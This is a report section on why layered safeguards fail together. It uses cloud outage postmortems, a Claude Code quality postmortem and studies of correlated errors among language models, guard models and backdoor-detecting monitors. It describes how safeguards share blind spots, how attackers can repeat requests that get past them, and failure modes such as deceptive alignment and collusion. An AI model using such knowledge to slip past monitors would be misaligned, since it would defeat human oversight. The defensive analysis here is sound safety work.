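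*Kubernetes Misconfigurations in the Wild* (Ghorab, Abdel Latif and Saied, 2026) compared early and stable versions of 73 projects for Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across many machines. Three scanning tools found 336 misconfigurations in the early versions. By the stable release, developers had fixed 72 of them, about a fifth, and introduced 21 new ones. They fixed 55% of the problems with resource limits and health checks, but only 16% of those with access and privileges.

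Rasmussen's account would predict this gap. A program with no memory limit eventually causes a crash and somebody fixes it, while an overly broad permission causes no trouble until an attacker uses it. But developers may instead have looked at some of the security warnings and decided they didn't matter, which a scanner can't distinguish from neglect. These flaws were also in the recorded settings, so they are related to drift but not an example of it.

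*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) covers incidents in Microsoft's generative-AI services from June 2020 to February 2024. Configuration problems caused 24.5% of the severe incidents that the researchers classified. Configuration updates, which can make one component incompatible with others, accounted for 6.4 percentage points of that total. A further 6.3% of the incidents came from bugs that engineers could fix only by changing more than one service. In 3.8% of severe incidents, the main symptom was a faulty content filter, which either let harmful material through or blocked legitimate prompts.

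Microsoft's monitors also missed many generative-AI incidents. People reported 38.3% of them, compared with 13.7% of incidents in other cloud services. Chen and colleagues attribute this partly to the products being new, with nearly half still in development or preview, and partly to monitors that engineers had adapted from other kinds of service. Configuration errors are common outside AI too. *Cloud Uptime Archive* (2025) found them to be the most common cause in the failure reports of both Microsoft's Azure and Google Cloud.

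None of these percentages measures how fast safeguards lose their independence, and current drift research is badly suited to measuring it. That research studies drift that creates differences between things that should match, such as a running system and its files, or two copies of one server. Ghorab and colleagues describe a configuration that specifies the "latest" version of a program, so different machines may fetch different versions. For safeguards, the more dangerous kind of drift makes parts that should differ become alike. If a classifier and a monitor are both set to use the latest version of the same language model, each new release can give both of them the same new blind spot.

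None of the studies discussed here measures this second kind of drift, and their method would be unlikely to detect it. The studies compare a system with its own record, an earlier version of itself or a list of known mistakes, and two safeguards that have become more similar can pass all three comparisons. Tools that alert engineers to drift have the same limit. In the translation example, they would have found no drift because the classifier team updated its files properly.

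The usual fix for mismatched settings can create a shared dependency between safeguards. A company may move the settings into one central file that every service reads. This keeps them consistent, but a wrong value in the file can then affect all the safeguards that use it at the same time.

### Three changes to Claude Code

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a postmortem from April 2026, describes in detail how separate changes, each with a sensible purpose, got past the company's checks. It explains why Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, seemed to some users to have got worse that spring. The postmortem concerns product quality, not a safeguard failure, and it doesn't measure joint misses, but it records local changes and how long they took to find.

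| Shipped | Change | Cost it was meant to reduce | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March | Lower the default reasoning effort from high to medium | Long delays that made the program look frozen | 7 April |
| 26 March | Clear old reasoning from sessions idle for more than an hour | Delay when users resumed a session | 10 April |
| 16 April | Tell the model to keep its text short | Wordy output | 20 April |

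In the first change, Anthropic deliberately accepted slightly less intelligent results because medium effort had much shorter delays on most tasks in its internal tests. Users soon complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to see and change, but most users stayed on the default, so one team's choice of default decided how the product behaved for most of them.

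The second change was supposed to make Claude Code clear the old reasoning once, when the user came back. Because of a bug, Claude Code kept clearing reasoning at every later turn, so Claude continued working with less and less record of the reasons for its actions. Users saw forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool. The bug had passed human and automated code reviews, unit tests (which check small pieces of code separately), end-to-end tests, automated verification and use by Anthropic's own staff.

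In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, this bug was a difficult input for all the checks at once. It lay where three components meet: Claude Code's handling of the conversation, the programming interface and the model's extended thinking. It also appeared only in sessions left idle for over an hour, which are probably rare in any kind of test. The fact that it passed every check doesn't prove that the checks tend to fail together, because the same is true of every bug that reaches users.

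Two unrelated experiments then hid the bug from the people looking for it. One tested message queuing and ran only inside the company. The other changed how Claude Code displays the model's reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, so staff missed it even when they tested the version customers used. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. The teams running these experiments had no reason to think they were affecting anyone's ability to detect a fault. An experiment on one safeguard could hide a fault in another in the same way.

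Anthropic later reran its automated reviewer on the faulty code, along with the other repositories needed to understand it. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug, but the older Opus 4.6 did not. The company is now giving its code reviews access to more repositories. The test covered only one bug, but it supports the idea that a reviewer needs to see the neighbouring components as well as the change.

The third change comes closest to a shared dependency. Opus 4.7 tends to be wordy, so Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's request. The line limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Anthropic found no problem in several weeks of internal testing. But the instruction also applied to Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and one test in a later, broader set showed a 3% drop for both Opus models.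 Because the models all received the same prompt, a change meant to fix one model's wordiness caused a fault in several models on the same day. Anthropic has since told its developers to restrict changes meant for one model to that model.

The problems were harder to diagnose because the first two changes overlapped for twelve days and affected different portions of the traffic. Together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Early reports were hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback, and Anthropic's tests did not reproduce the problems at first.

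The company has promised wider tests for every change to the system prompt, gradual releases, waiting periods for changes that might make the model less capable, and more staff using the exact public version. These should catch more faults like this, but they would not stop the second team in the coursework example unless the wider tests ran both layers on the same requests.

Safeguard teams also lack the source of information that helped Anthropic most, which was reports from users. Customers noticed that Claude Code was forgetting things, and some sent examples that engineers could reproduce. Someone who gets an exploit past two safeguards has no reason to report it.

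## Cloud outages in which redundant parts failed together

Cloud providers keep spare copies of nearly everything they run. They divide the world into regions and each region into zones, so that a fault in one place should leave the others working. When the copies fail together anyway, the company often publishes a postmortem, its own account of what caused the incident and why nobody caught it earlier. The best postmortems trace, minute by minute, how parts that engineers had deliberately separated still depended on the same thing.

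### Spare controllers that read the same records

DynamoDB is a database run by AWS, Amazon's cloud business, and many other AWS services store data in it. Programs find it through DNS, which translates names into servers' numerical addresses. DynamoDB has so many servers, and they change so often, that software has to keep the DNS records up to date. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia* explains how that software emptied the most important record on the night of 19 October 2025.

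One component, the Planner, regularly writes a plan that lists which machines should receive the traffic for each address. Another, the Enactor, puts the plan into effect. AWS ran three Enactors in three separate zones and describes them as fully independent. If one zone lost power, the other two could carry on. But all three updated the same DNS records, and each could delete plans that another was using. The failure took four steps:

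1. One Enactor picked up a plan, checked that it was newer than the plan in force, and then ran into unusually long delays.
2. The Planner meanwhile wrote many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied the newest.
3. The delayed Enactor reached DynamoDB's main regional address and overwrote the new plan with its old one. Its check was out of date by then, so it didn't prevent this.
4. The second Enactor finished and ran its usual clean-up, which deletes plans many generations old. It deleted the plan that was now in force.

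The deletion removed every address from the record, so programs could no longer find DynamoDB in that region. It also left the system in an inconsistent state that stopped all three Enactors from applying further plans, and engineers had to repair it by hand. Running three Enactors protects against the loss of a zone, but not against a bad record that blocks all three.

AWS attributes the failure to a latent defect and names no recent change that triggered it. Ordinary testing would probably have missed the defect, because it appeared only when one Enactor was very slow while another was cleaning up. AWS switched off the Planner and Enactors worldwide until it could fix the timing fault and add protection against incorrect plans. DynamoDB was unreliable for just under three hours, but the failures this caused in other services lasted until the following afternoon, fourteen and a half hours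 after the outage began.

A year later, a power failure at a Google data centre in the UK also involved spare controllers. Google Cloud (2026) describes a building with two mains feeds, A and B, a bank of diesel generators, and batteries that last about five minutes. A controller starts the generators when the mains fails, and a spare controller can take over. After a generator test on 14 October 2026 revealed problems, staff opened the circuit breaker on feed B for repairs and ran the whole building from feed A. On 20 October, an underground cable fault outside the site cut feed A.

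The generators never started because the controllers' sensors measured voltage on the utility's side of the breakers, where feed B was still live even though the building could not draw power from it. Both controllers ran identical logic and read the same sensors, so both registered a healthy supply. The standby could have taken over if the other controller had broken, but here it made the same error. Staff then tried to transfer the load remotely, but the same voltage reading blocked the transfer. The batteries ran out, and customers were affected for about six hours.

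Testing the generators with both breakers closed would not have exposed this fault, because a loss of mains power would then have removed the voltage from both sensors. Opening a breaker for a repair was a sensible local change, but it left the building without automatic protection against the loss of feed A for up to six days, while the power supply looked normal. The controllers now check the breakers' positions as well as the voltage. Google also set out to check the controllers at similar sites around the world and froze planned maintenance there.

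### Data that bypasses the staged release

Careful companies release new software in stages, starting with a few machines or one region, so that they can catch faults before they spread widely. Google and Cloudflare both did this before their 2025 outages, but the data that caused each outage went out by a faster route.

Google's outage began in Service Control, the system that checks whether each request to a Google Cloud service is authorised and within its quota. Service Control runs separately in each region and reads its policies from a regional database. According to Google's incident report, reposted in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), engineers added a new kind of quota check on 29 May 2025 and released it region by region. The new code ran only when a particular kind of policy was present, and no such policy existed during the rollout, so the release passed every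 stage without running the code that later failed.

Two weeks later, on 12 June, a quota policy with blank fields was inserted into Google's databases, which copied it to every region within seconds because quotas apply worldwide. Service Control had no code to handle the blank fields, so it crashed in every region.

Google's engineers identified the cause within ten minutes. They had built a switch to disable that code and finished applying it about forty minutes into the incident. In the largest regions, so many copies of Service Control restarted at once that they overloaded the database they all depended on, and one region took up to two hours and forty minutes to recover. An early Google timeline in TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage* (2025) gives a total length of three hours, while Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident* (2025) gives nearly seven and a half hours until the incident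 was resolved.

Google promised to put such changes behind flags that are off by default, and to spread global data gradually enough to notice a fault. It also said that Service Control would in future fail open, letting traffic through when a check is unavailable. This is reasonable for a quota system, where a missed check allows some extra usage. But if a classifier that screens requests about biological weapons failed open, those requests would go through unscreened during an outage.

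Cloudflare's outage on 18 November 2025 came from a file meant to keep a defence up to date. The company carries and filters traffic for other people's websites, and its Bot Management product scores how likely each request is to be automated. The scoring model reads a list of traits called a feature file. Because bot operators change tactics quickly, a database query regenerates this file every few minutes and Cloudflare sends it to its whole network (Cloudflare, 2025).

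That morning, engineers were gradually changing the permissions on the database to make it more secure. The change made a second set of tables visible to the query. Whoever wrote the query had assumed that only one set would be visible, so the query began to return duplicate entries. The file normally held about 60 features, and the traffic-handling software had room for 200. The new file exceeded the limit, and the software crashed.

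Releasing the permission change gradually did not contain the damage, because any updated part of the database could produce a bad file for the entire network. It also made the diagnosis harder. Every five minutes the query ran on either an updated or an old part of the database, so the network received either a bad file or a good one and kept failing and recovering. The engineers suspected an attack, and they became more suspicious when Cloudflare's status page, which the company hosts elsewhere so that it doesn't depend on Cloudflare, coincidentally went down at the same time. Most traffic was flowing again after about three hours, and the last services recovered about two and a half hours later.

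Cloudflare was also moving customers from an old version of its traffic software to a new one. Both versions read the same feature file, so both failed, though in different ways. The new one returned visible errors. The old one kept serving pages but gave every request a score of zero, so websites that used the score to block bots began turning away people.

Google and Cloudflare trusted this data because it came from inside the company. Cloudflare has since promised to check the configuration files it generates as strictly as user input. An AI company could have a similar gap without noticing. For example, it might try each new classifier on 1% of traffic but send its list of prohibited topics to the classifier, the monitor and the reviewers' software all at once. The staged release would then protect it against bad code but not against a bad list.

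### Recovery that assumes everything else still works

Redundant systems need rules for taking a faulty part out of service. These rules usually assume that the fault is local and the remaining parts are healthy. That assumption was wrong in Facebook's outage of 4 October 2021.

Facebook's data centres communicate over a private network called the backbone. Facebook's *More details about the October 4 outage* (2021) recounts how, during routine maintenance, a command meant to measure the backbone's spare capacity disconnected the whole backbone. Facebook had an audit tool to stop such commands, but a bug kept it from stopping this one. The company's DNS servers were in smaller facilities outside the main data centres. If a facility lost contact with the data centres, its servers were set to cancel the announcements that tell other networks how to reach them. This rule works well when one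 site has a broken connection, because other sites can answer in its place. With the backbone down, every site applied the rule at the same time, so nobody could reach the DNS servers even though they were still running.

Facebook's engineers then couldn't repair the network remotely, because the outage had taken down both the ordinary network and the out-of-band network, a separate route that operators keep for emergencies. Many of the internal tools for investigating outages also failed without DNS. Facebook had to send people to the data centres, where locks and tamper-resistant equipment meant to keep out intruders slowed them down. ThousandEyes, a company that monitors networks, counted more than seven hours of downtime.

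Facebook had rehearsed large failures for years by taking a service, a data centre or a whole region offline. Those drills helped it restart safely, but it had never rehearsed losing the backbone, and it promised to look for ways to do so. Facebook didn't identify the command or the bug in its account. It also didn't explain why the emergency network failed along with the ordinary one, which is the dependency other companies would most like to understand. When Communications of the ACM asked about the audit tool, a spokesman said the company had nothing to add.

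In November 2026 a similar rule spread a failure through Microsoft's servers. Exchange Online, the company's email service, receives its traffic through a large group of gateway servers, and if one stops responding, its traffic moves to the next. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*, reports from Microsoft's preliminary account that a July update had given all the gateway servers the same defect. Under heavy load, parts of a Windows process got stuck waiting for each other until the server ran out of processing power and memory. Microsoft had tested the update under load, but mostly on machines with fewer processor cores, where the problem was milder.

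On 12 November, Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service, switched its traffic to the Exchange gateways while some of the gateways' capacity was out of service. The extra load overwhelmed some servers. Their traffic moved to healthy servers, which then failed too. Within two hours, more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive. Microsoft (2026) adds in its final report that the load coincided with peak traffic in North America and would have been within normal limits without the defect.

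Engineers also couldn't undo the defect with Microsoft's usual tools for reversing a release, which work on recent changes, because it had been in place for more than three months. They had to write a new update. The disruption lasted nearly 24 hours, according to the times in 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*, a summary of the final report. The causes given in early postmortems can change. Microsoft's preliminary report blamed the missing capacity on an unrelated problem from the day before, but within a week the company had revised this, and the final report attributes it to planned maintenance.

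AWS had similar trouble after it repaired DynamoDB. The service that rents out virtual servers keeps a short lease on each physical machine and needs DynamoDB to renew it. When DynamoDB returned, so many leases had expired that the new ones timed out before the service could finish renewing them all. AWS had no established procedure for this. Later, an automatic health check tested new servers before their network settings had arrived and marked healthy equipment as faulty. The system repeatedly removed that equipment from service and put it back until engineers turned off the automatic removal.

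Tools that customers needed during the outages also depended on the failed systems. Google took about an hour to post its first notice because its status page ran on the infrastructure that was down. Some customers ran their own monitoring on Google Cloud and received no warning. Cloudflare's customers could not log in to change their settings because the login page used a Cloudflare product to check that they were human.

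AWS had prepared better. Its support site moved to another region as planned, and AWS had designed the site to skip a check on customers' accounts if the check failed to respond. During the outage, however, the check responded with invalid data, and the site locked out legitimate customers. Most safeguard misses resemble this failure, because a classifier that lets a harmful request through usually responds on time and in the correct format but gives the wrong answer.

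### Old dependencies and new triggers

The table sorts the six outages by what the redundant parts had in common. Some fit more than one description.

| Outage | What the parts shared | Kind of dependency | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, October 2021 | The backbone | Failover and repair tools that need the failed system | A mistaken command |
| Google Cloud, June 2025 | Policy data | Globally copied configuration; an assumption about input | New code, then a policy with blank fields |
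| AWS, October 2025 | DNS records and plans | Common state | An unusual delay |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | The feature file | Globally copied configuration; an assumption about input | A change to database permissions |
| Google Cloud, October 2026 | Sensors and control logic | An assumption about input | A repair with one breaker open |
| Microsoft, November 2026 | Defective software | Common software; failover that assumes healthy spares | A surge of traffic on reduced capacity |

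In all six outages, the parts seem to have shared something before the day of the outage, often by design. Google copied quota policies worldwide because quotas apply worldwide. AWS used one plan for the whole region because that simplified capacity management. Later changes made some of these arrangements dangerous. Google's code of 29 May and Microsoft's July update each introduced a defect into something that many copies already ran, and Cloudflare's permission change made an old assumption false. AWS and Facebook don't say when the faults in AWS's Enactors and Facebook's audit tool arose, so outsiders can't tell whether they were present from the start.

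This differs from the translation example in the previous section, where a change creates a new dependency, but three details in the postmortems come closer to it. The failover that moved Teams traffic made Teams and Exchange rely on the same gateways. Cloudflare's new version of its traffic software inherited the old feature file. AWS had recently added another DynamoDB address, for a newer version of the internet's addressing system, that drew on the same capacity as the main one. None of these was the sole cause of its outage.

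The outages are therefore stronger evidence that local changes can trigger failures through existing shared dependencies than that they create new ones. An AI company that checked only for new connections between its safeguards would miss most of the kinds of problems in the table. It would also need to check which existing connections a change makes riskier.

Operators don't necessarily remove a dependency once they know about it. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts* describes an earlier outage in the same part of the United States that also spread from DynamoDB to services that relied on it. AWS presumably decided that the convenience of relying on DynamoDB was worth the risk, and it may have been right, since outages as large as the one in 2025 are rare.

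The failure of the US air-traffic network in November 2026 looks similar, but the evidence is weaker. On 13 November the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded flights nationwide for hours, according to KSL's *Cause of FAA systems failure that grounded flights nationwide identified, contractor says*. *Data Surge Linked to Nationwide FAA Outage* (Ryan, 2026) reports 17 affected control centres, and Gulf News' *How a router installation in rural Arkansas brought US air travel* reports 16,000 cancelled flights. The agency's contractor found that incompatible routers had flooded the network with messages, according to Scripps News' *Contractor reveals what triggered nationwide FAA ground stop* (2026). The head of the FAA told Congress that installing a new router on a flawed fibre-optic line caused the disruption, according to Scripps News' *FAA leader explains how faulty technology in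 Arkansas disrupted air traffic* (2026).

A local installation evidently affected many centres through their shared network. But the evidence comes from news reports of testimony and a contractor's findings, which are a poor basis for judging which backups should have worked or what they had in common. The case supports the general pattern but adds little to it.

Six postmortems also can't show how common any of these causes is. The larger incident studies in the previous section found that configuration errors are a frequent cause, and configuration played a part in several of the outages here. But those studies count what started an incident, so they can count a configuration error that disables one server the same way as one that disables every region.

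### Why a joint miss is harder to notice than an outage

Outages are easy to detect. Google's engineers were investigating the Service Control failure within two minutes. At Cloudflare, an automated test detected the problem three minutes after the first customers saw errors. By contrast, the internal flag that disabled Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers on some platforms remained in place for about eleven months, even though it was easier to find than most safeguard faults.

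Failures are even harder to see when safeguards are running but miss the same cases. In the report's first table, the number of requests that at least one of the two layers stopped fell from 990 to 940 when the layers came to miss the same cases. That number would have fallen by almost the same amount if the layers had stayed independent and attackers had sent 5% fewer requests. Comparing the total with each layer's own count could separate the two explanations, but somebody has to think of doing it, and false alarms make the comparison less clear.

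A day when AI safeguards miss every harmful request can look the same as a day with no harmful requests. Cloud companies rarely have this problem because customers notice when they can't open a page.

The closest comparisons to AI safeguards are the faults that stayed hidden before the outages. Google's faulty code was in every region for two weeks, Microsoft's defect went unnoticed for more than three months, and the UK data centre had lost its automatic generator start while its power supply still looked normal. In each case, the dependency stayed hidden until some event turned it into a visible failure. Safeguards can also lose their independence without anyone noticing, but there may never be a visible failure to reveal it.

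Cloudflare's outage also weakened its email filter, which is a safeguard. The filter lost access to a source of data on senders' reputations and became less accurate at detecting spam, while mail continued to arrive normally. Cloudflare noticed no serious effect on customers from this. If it had been the only fault that day, it would probably have attracted much less attention, and Cloudflare might not have published a postmortem.

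Public postmortems are a selective record. AWS commits to publishing one when an incident has "broad and significant customer impact" and affects a large part of a service. Smaller incidents, near misses and dependencies that have never caused trouble don't have to appear. Postmortems also cover successful redundancy only briefly. During the DynamoDB outage, for example, customers who kept copies of their tables in other regions could still use them, though updates to and from the affected region were delayed.

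Postmortems alone are not enough to calculate a beta factor, the share of failures with a common cause. The calculation also needs a count of the times one copy failed and the others took over, and customers never hear about most of those. A provider's internal records might contain that count. An estimate based only on published outages would be far too high, because redundancy had failed in nearly all of them.

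AI safeguards also differ from these cloud systems in what triggers a failure. AWS's fault needed an unlikely coincidence of timing, and the UK data centre's needed a cable to break during a repair. Such events may stay rare, whereas an attacker who finds a request that gets past the safeguards can repeat it at will.

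## Safeguards built on the same model, data or written policy

The cloud systems in the last section failed together because their parts shared records, files, software or sensors. AI safeguards can also share what they learned before deployment, which diagrams of the running system don't show.

Safeguards can share blind spots when they are built on the same base model. Developers usually make a safeguard by fine-tuning a general language model, which means training it further on examples of the task, and the safeguard inherits much of what the base model can and can't recognise. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for safety evaluation, covers thirteen published guard models, which classify prompts and answers as safe or unsafe. Six of them descend from Meta's Llama models. The larger version of Meta's LlamaGuard-3 and Nvidia's NemotronGuard both start from Llama-3.1, so a company that used both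 would still depend on a single base model, even though the safeguards come from different vendors.

Guard models may also inherit flaws from the models they are built on. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) describes two guard models, one from Nvidia and one from IBM, that answered harmful prompts instead of classifying them in 13.6% and 11.1% of their responses, respectively. The suggested cause, still a hypothesis, is that both began as chat assistants. If it is right, buying from two vendors would not have removed the weakness.

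Safeguards can also share weaknesses through their training examples. *Unified Multi-Task Learning & Model Fusion for Efficient Language Model Guardrailing* (2025) describes a typical method. Someone writes a policy listing allowed and forbidden behaviour, and a language model uses it to generate prompts labelled safe or unsafe, then reviews its own labels. If the model never writes about some kind of harm, the training set will not cover it. If it mislabels some prompts, its review may not correct them. *BARRED* (2026) warns that synthetic training sets often lack variety and contain many wrong labels. Safeguards trained on the same set can acquire the same gaps and errors.

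A shared written policy causes a problem that is harder to fix. If the policy omits a type of harmful request, a classifier trained on it and a reviewer who follows it will both allow such requests. Test cases written from the same policy will count these requests as harmless, so neither layer's measured miss rate will rise.

Two safeguards tuned on the same test cases both keep any weaknesses those cases don't cover, and sharing a grader has a similar effect. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a small Qwen model that was given extra safety training. To grade the result, the developers deliberately avoided their own guard model, Qwen3Guard. They instead used WildGuard, which descends from a Mistral model, and a much larger Qwen model, which may share blind spots with the small one.

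### What a change of vendor removes

Ghanem sorts these dependencies into six dimensions, which the table applies to safeguards.

| Dimension | What two safeguards might share | Does a different vendor remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Data provenance | Public text or synthetic training examples | Usually not |
| Model lineage | A base model, or a teacher whose outputs both learned from | Partly |
| Training procedure and vendor | One company's safety training and test suites | Yes |
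| Toolchain and context | System prompts, retrieved documents, software around the model | No |
| Verification method | Reliance on learned models, with no fixed rules or proofs | No |
| Basis of judgement | The written policy that both apply | No |

Using different vendors only partly removes shared model lineage, because vendors build on each other's models, sometimes without saying so. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared a Google model with one from the company Writer. When both models got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two models.

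A fixed rule, such as a limit on how many requests an account can send, doesn't inherit a language model's blind spots, but it catches only what its author designed it to catch. If the written policy permits a harm, neither rules nor models can help, and the people who own the policy have to notice the gap and fix it.

Ghanem hypothesizes that measured overlap in two components' data, lineage and training will predict how often they fail together better than vendor names will. He says the hypothesis would be refuted if vendor identity alone explained most of the differences between pairs.

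### A constructed example over one year

This example and its numbers are invented. A company starts the year with a classifier and a monitor built on models from different developers. Of 1,000 harmful requests, each misses 100. The classifier is weak on rare languages, and the monitor is weak on harmful steps buried in long documents.

In March the classifier team moves to the company's newest in-house model, which misses fewer requests overall but is weak on harmful requests phrased as fault reports. These make up 100 of the 1,000 requests. The new classifier misses 54 of these, but the old monitor catches nearly all of them. In June the monitor team moves to the same model for the same reasons.

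In September both teams train their layers on synthetic examples that the in-house model wrote and labelled. This halves the layers' misses on everything except fault reports. The model wrongly labels some fault reports as harmless, so both layers learn to let the same 40 through. In December both teams patch their layers against the company's incident list. This halves their other misses but doesn't fix the 40, which aren't on the list because it includes only requests that somebody has noticed.

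| Month | Change | Classifier misses | Monitor misses | Both miss | Both would miss if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Different models | 100 | 100 | 7.5 | 10.0 |
| March | Classifier moves to the in-house model | 90 | 100 | 6.5 | 9.0 |
| June | Monitor moves to the in-house model | 90 | 90 | 30.6 | 8.1 |
| September | Both train on the same synthetic data | 70 | 70 | 42.8 | 4.9 |
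| December | Both patch against the same incidents | 55 | 55 | 40.7 | 3.0 |

The joint misses are expected values, and they assume that the layers miss independently within each kind of request, apart from the 40.

Each team can report steady progress over the year, with 45% fewer misses in December than in January, but joint misses rise more than fivefold. Most of that increase comes in June, and a joint test in March would have supported choosing the in-house model. The December patches cut each layer's misses by about 20% but joint misses by only 5%, because they fix cases that at least one person or system had already noticed.

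The example assumes a large weak spot that comes with the model. How realistic this is depends on how similar real models' mistakes are.

### How similar language models' mistakes are

Kim and colleagues analyzed answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, covering 349 models on Hugging Face's and 71 on Stanford's Helm. When both models in a pair were wrong on a Hugging Face question, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 12.7% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On Helm, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance.

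Two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers 6.6 percentage points more often on Hugging Face and 2.2 points more often on Helm. Sharing an architecture raised agreement by 7.6 points on Hugging Face, the only leaderboard where Kim and colleagues could measure this. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, they agreed about 5 points more often on Hugging Face and 13.5 points more often on Helm. So on Helm, two strong models from different companies would be expected to agree on wrong answers more often than two average models from the same company.

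These percentages can't go into the formula for joint misses. A safeguard can miss a harmful request only by letting it through, so two safeguards that both miss always give the same wrong answer. The relevant measure for safeguards is how often they are wrong on the same request. Kim and colleagues found that models acquire the same misconceptions, which makes such overlap more likely, but their results don't measure it.

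Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that comes closer, called CAPA:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

CAPA subtracts the agreement that two independent models with the same accuracy would show by chance. For example, two independent models that are each right 90% of the time would both be right on 81% of questions. A CAPA of zero means that the models agree no more than independent ones would, and higher values mean that their mistakes overlap more. The measure also accounts for the probability that each model gives to each answer.

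Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The more accurate the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped. Harder questions produced only slightly more similarity, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend.

In another experiment, nine models judged free-text answers by 39 models without seeing the correct answers, much as a monitor judges whether another model's output is acceptable. The judges gave higher scores to models more like themselves, and the correlation between similarity and score averaged 0.84. Accuracy explained part of this, because accurate models resemble good judges and also give better answers. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained, depending on the judge. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers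 correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%).

More recent models show the same pattern. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested fifteen models from nine providers, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.1. On a mixed set of questions, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.53 when they came from the same provider and 0.46 when they came from different providers. On a harder set, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38. Changing provider reduced the correlation by about 13% on the mixed set and 5% on the harder one. Part of the remaining correlation comes from questions that are hard for every model, the cause that Eckhardt and Lee described.

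Chen also gave 79 science questions to a larger group of models in two formats. In the multiple-choice format, there was no question that every model got wrong, but there were ten when the answer options were removed. Multiple-choice tests can therefore hide shared failures, because some model will often guess right. A safeguard that chooses between allowing and blocking may be closer to the multiple-choice format, so the higher rate of shared failure might not apply to it. None of these experiments involved an attacker trying to get harmful content past a safeguard.

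### Tests on monitors and guard models

Evidence from actual safeguards gives less support to the idea that lineage matters. *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (Jha, 2026) tested 24 monitors from nine lineages on programs, some of which contained a deliberate backdoor. It scored the monitors on how well they ranked backdoored programs above clean ones while flagging at most a tenth of the clean ones. Scores ranged from 0.028 to 0.803, where random ranking would score 0.05 and perfect ranking would score 1.

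Pairing a monitor with a partner from another lineage gave no measurable benefit over pairing it with an equally capable partner from the same lineage. The mixed pairs' combined score was 0.008 lower, a difference that could easily be chance. Monitors from the same lineage agreed slightly more, by 0.064 on a correlation scale, but this could be chance too. In an earlier group of 22 monitors, that gap was 0.104 and statistically significant, but it shrank when Jha added two more. He concludes that such figures depend heavily on which monitors are in the group.

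Better monitors agreed with each other much more than weak ones did, which looks like the trend that Goel and colleagues found. Jha offers a more reassuring explanation, that good monitors agreed largely because they found the same real backdoors. He separated the agreement due to how detectable each backdoor is from the agreement due to the monitors' own errors, and only the first grew with skill. High agreement between two safeguards therefore doesn't prove that they share blind spots.

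Jha used only one to six monitors per lineage, none with more than 32 billion parameters. His results rule out a large benefit from mixing lineages on this task, but he could have missed a small one, and frontier models might behave differently.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, attacked seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an older open model. They tried to elicit the same 100 harmful behaviours past each safeguard, then measured how strongly the successes correlated between pairs of safeguards. The correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.65, excluding pairs with the guard model, which blocked almost everything. But two runs of the same attack with no safeguard in place correlated at 0.62, and no pair of safeguards was clearly above that level. Even two probes applied to the same network and trained on the same data reached only 0.65.

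Some behaviours were easy to elicit from Vicuna and others were hard, and this difference accounted for 71% of the association between the safeguards. On a second model that refused more often, it accounted for only 34%. The study is seriously limited as a test of shared blind spots because four of the seven safeguards changed almost none of the model's responses to the attack prompts, so their results show little about which harmful requests each would catch.

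Neither study tested the combination in the constructed example, where two strong safeguards are derived from the same recent model and trained on the same synthetic data. The studies are still reason to doubt that the effect is always as large as in the example, and to measure it.

### Alignment techniques that share a training pipeline

Refusal training is itself the product of several techniques, and these can share weaknesses too. Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques against seven conditions in which a technique might fail:

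- Cost: developers won't accept the expense or lost performance that the technique requires.
- Capability: AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps.
- Deception: models learn early in training to pretend to be aligned.
- Collusion: AI systems cooperate against the people overseeing them.
- Narrow training: fine-tuning on one bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave generally.
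- Evaluation: checking a piece of work is hardly easier than doing it.
- Generalisation: a model behaves well in training and dangerously elsewhere.

| Technique | How it is meant to work | Conditions in which it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | People rate outputs, and training favours what they prefer | Capability, deception, narrow training, evaluation, generalisation |
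| Reinforcement learning from AI feedback | An AI does the rating, guided by written principles | Capability, deception, collusion, narrow training, evaluation, generalisation |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | Capability, deception, collusion, narrow training, evaluation, generalisation |
| Debate | Two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge | Capability, collusion, narrow training, evaluation, generalisation; cost unclear |
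| Representation engineering | Engineers alter the internal activations linked to concepts such as honesty | Deception, generalisation |
| Scientist AI | A system explains and predicts but pursues no goals | Cost; capability and collusion unclear |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks into easier ones for AIs, which then learn the whole task | Cost, generalisation |

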